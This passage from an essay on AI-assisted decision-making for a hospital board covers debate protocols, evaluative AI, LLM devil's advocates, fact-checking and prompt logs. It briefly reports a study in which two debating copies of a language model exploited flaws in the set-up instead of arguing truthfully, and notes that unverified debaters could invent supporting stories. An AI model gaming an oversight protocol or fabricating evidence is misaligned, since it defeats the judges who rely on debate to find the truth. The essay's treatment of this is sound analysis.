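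*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives a simplified account of the scoring. In each round, the judge checks whether the estimator's new probabilities fit the one it gave before. In round *k*, the prover gains r^k points if it predicted the direction of the error correctly and loses r^k if it didn't, where *r* is greater than 2. Each round therefore counts for more than all the earlier ones together. With *r* = 3, the first three rounds are worth 3, 9 and 27 points, so an honest prover that exposes a false estimate in the third round has a positive total even if it lost the first two.

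A prover gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't locate itself. Suppose both models can determine that one of the forty assumptions is false, but neither can identify which. The estimator can assign each assumption a probability of 97.5 percent, and the prover can't identify which probability is too high. Its guesses will be no better than chance, and its average reward will be close to zero.

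The drawback is that some honest arguments fail too. If a true conclusion needs all forty assumptions to hold, the estimator can reject it by assigning each one a slightly lower probability. The protocol guarantees success to an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Separate lines of evidence help make an argument stable. If three independent reports are each 90 percent likely to be right, and the conclusion needs only two of them to be right, it is about 97 percent likely to hold.

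The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had corrected the definition by July 2026. Beth Barnes, who had run into the problem in her own experiments with human debaters, admired the mathematics of the first version but did not think it solved her original examples. She pointed out that its stability condition excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that depends on every step. In the same discussion, Irving said the method also requires an estimator about as knowledgeable and capable as the prover.

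There is little evidence from practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a language model to play the two roles, and the copies learned to exploit weaknesses in the set-up instead of arguing truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn. But their model had only about a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and a larger one might do better.

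A hospital board can't run this protocol, but its members can apply the idea by asking each side to base its case on a few separate facts and to say which of them could be false without changing the conclusion. Members should give little weight to forecast savings that would disappear if any one of forty assumptions were false, even when nobody has found an error.

### Evidence without a recommendation

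*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that systems address over-reliance by not giving a recommendation. In this approach, called evaluative AI, the person chooses which possibilities to examine, and the system provides evidence for and against each. The system may also suggest new possibilities or filter out unlikely ones.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested a version that used the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, in two experiments with people. Positive weights support a hypothesis, negative ones count against it, and the weights of independent pieces of evidence add up. People who used this system were less likely to reject good advice than people who saw only an AI's explanations. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that an earlier experiment with this approach found better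 decisions without any increase in decision time. However, according to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, the approach takes more mental effort and people may prefer a simple recommendation.

These systems differ from a chatbot in where the evidence comes from. *An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models*, by Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, describes one that sorts job advertisements into occupations. Separate programs calculate how much each feature of an advertisement, such as the word "architect", counts for or against each occupation. The language model only puts the results into words. No program can calculate how much 310 births a year count against a maternity unit, so a chatbot asked for evidence on both sides will choose the evidence itself. The member should give the chatbot the full briefing papers and compare its list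 of evidence with them.

### A devil's advocate for the group

A board may also agree too quickly, especially if its chair has strong views. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, proposed having a language model raise objections. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested this in groups whose members had unequal power. One junior member felt less isolated because "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But participants described the effect on decisions as subtle, and another junior member thought the extra effort was pointless if the outcome stayed the same.

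Larger experiments have tested models that chair or assist a discussion. In both experiments below, each person held some private information, so the group could find the best option only by sharing it.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an experiment in which 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. Help from GPT-4o led the groups to share more information, but neither it nor help from a human had a significant effect on their choice. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a better result from 138 groups of three choosing a job candidate. With a model's help, 56.5 percent agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6 percent without it. The model wasn't told which candidate was best. It raised objections as devil's advocate, but it also summarized the discussion and encouraged quiet members, so the experiment can't show how much the objections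 contributed.

The hospital board resembles these groups, since one member knows that the hospital stopped advertising for obstetricians last spring and another has the winter driving times. A model that asks each member what the others may not know could be more useful than one that objects to everything. If the model is assigned to object, the board should tell members so, or they may mistake a routine objection for a serious warning.

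### Checking facts apart from the argument

A reader following a persuasive argument may not stop to check its figures. Someone else can check them better from a bare list of claims, without knowing which option each claim supports. The checker looks for a source outside the conversation for each claim, then marks the claim as confirmed, wrong or impossible to verify.

Khan and colleagues think their results depended on a similar check, a program that verified quotations. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a story to support that answer, and the judge could not have found out. This supports reliable verification, but the case for hiding the conclusion from the checker rests only on reasoning.

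Looking things up is not enough. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people read a model's long answers, researched them online, and became more confident even in the wrong ones. People who look for confirmation will often find some, so the checker should look first at the original records, such as the ambulance service's log, and ask what would show the claim to be false.

A page can pass every check and still mislead by leaving things out, so the checker should also list relevant facts from the briefing papers that the page omitted.

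### Keeping the prompts and discarded drafts

The case of the cancelled humanities grants showed how much a prompt to a model can reveal. The board should therefore keep a file with every prompt, the documents pasted in, the model's name and version, and any instructions that a software supplier agrees to disclose.

A convincing draft is weaker evidence when it was chosen from several and the rest were discarded. Suppose a single draft would convince a reader for 80 percent of good options and 50 percent of bad ones. A convincing draft then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, and should raise her belief that the option is good from 50 to 62 percent. Now suppose the chair orders five drafts and sends only the most convincing. If the drafts succeed or fail independently, at least one will convince the reader for almost every good option and for 97 percent of bad ones. The likelihood ratio falls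 to 1.03 and her belief should rise only to 51 percent, but she can make this correction only if she knows about the other four drafts.

Khan and colleagues found a similar effect with language models as judges. The judges became less accurate when a lone consultant presented the most persuasive of several attempted arguments. But in debates, more persuasive models led to more accurate judgments, perhaps because the side with the right answer gained more from the added persuasiveness.

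A log can be incomplete, because the chair could write the memo on a private account and file only a harmless request. Members may also stop asking awkward questions if they expect the press to publish them. The board might therefore require a record only for text that somebody circulates, not for private exploration. No experiment cited here tests whether such a rule changes what people ask for.

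### The order of steps for the maternity unit

If the board has a week before the vote, it could combine these procedures as follows. The times for reading a debate draw on the experiments, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Step | Time | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The secretary opens a file for prompts and drafts | 15 minutes | Reasoning, and the evidence in the grants case |
| Each member writes a private view and proposes criteria | 20 minutes | Mainly reasoning |
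| The board agrees on criteria, options and a neutral question | 30 minutes | Reasoning from experiments on sycophancy |
| Members read the evidence for and against each option, without a recommendation | 30 minutes | Experiments on other tasks, with mixed results |
| A member of staff checks the claims and looks for omissions | Half a day | Experiments support verified evidence, and reasoning supports a separate checker |
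| Members read a debate between the two leading options | 15 minutes | Experiments with human judges, on questions with right answers |
| Members vote privately, then discuss and vote again | 10 minutes, plus the meeting | One experiment on combining votes |

Each member would spend about an hour and 45 minutes on this before the discussion. The fact-check comes before the debate so that both sides can argue from confirmed figures. If the board has less time, it could drop the debate and, like the nurse, just use the criteria and check the facts they depend on.

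The members would still have to decide how many roadside births are acceptable, because none of these steps settles that. But the shopkeeper would no longer have to rely on one memo the night before the meeting. If the chair still sent him one, he could look in the file for the request that produced it and, if it was missing, ask why.
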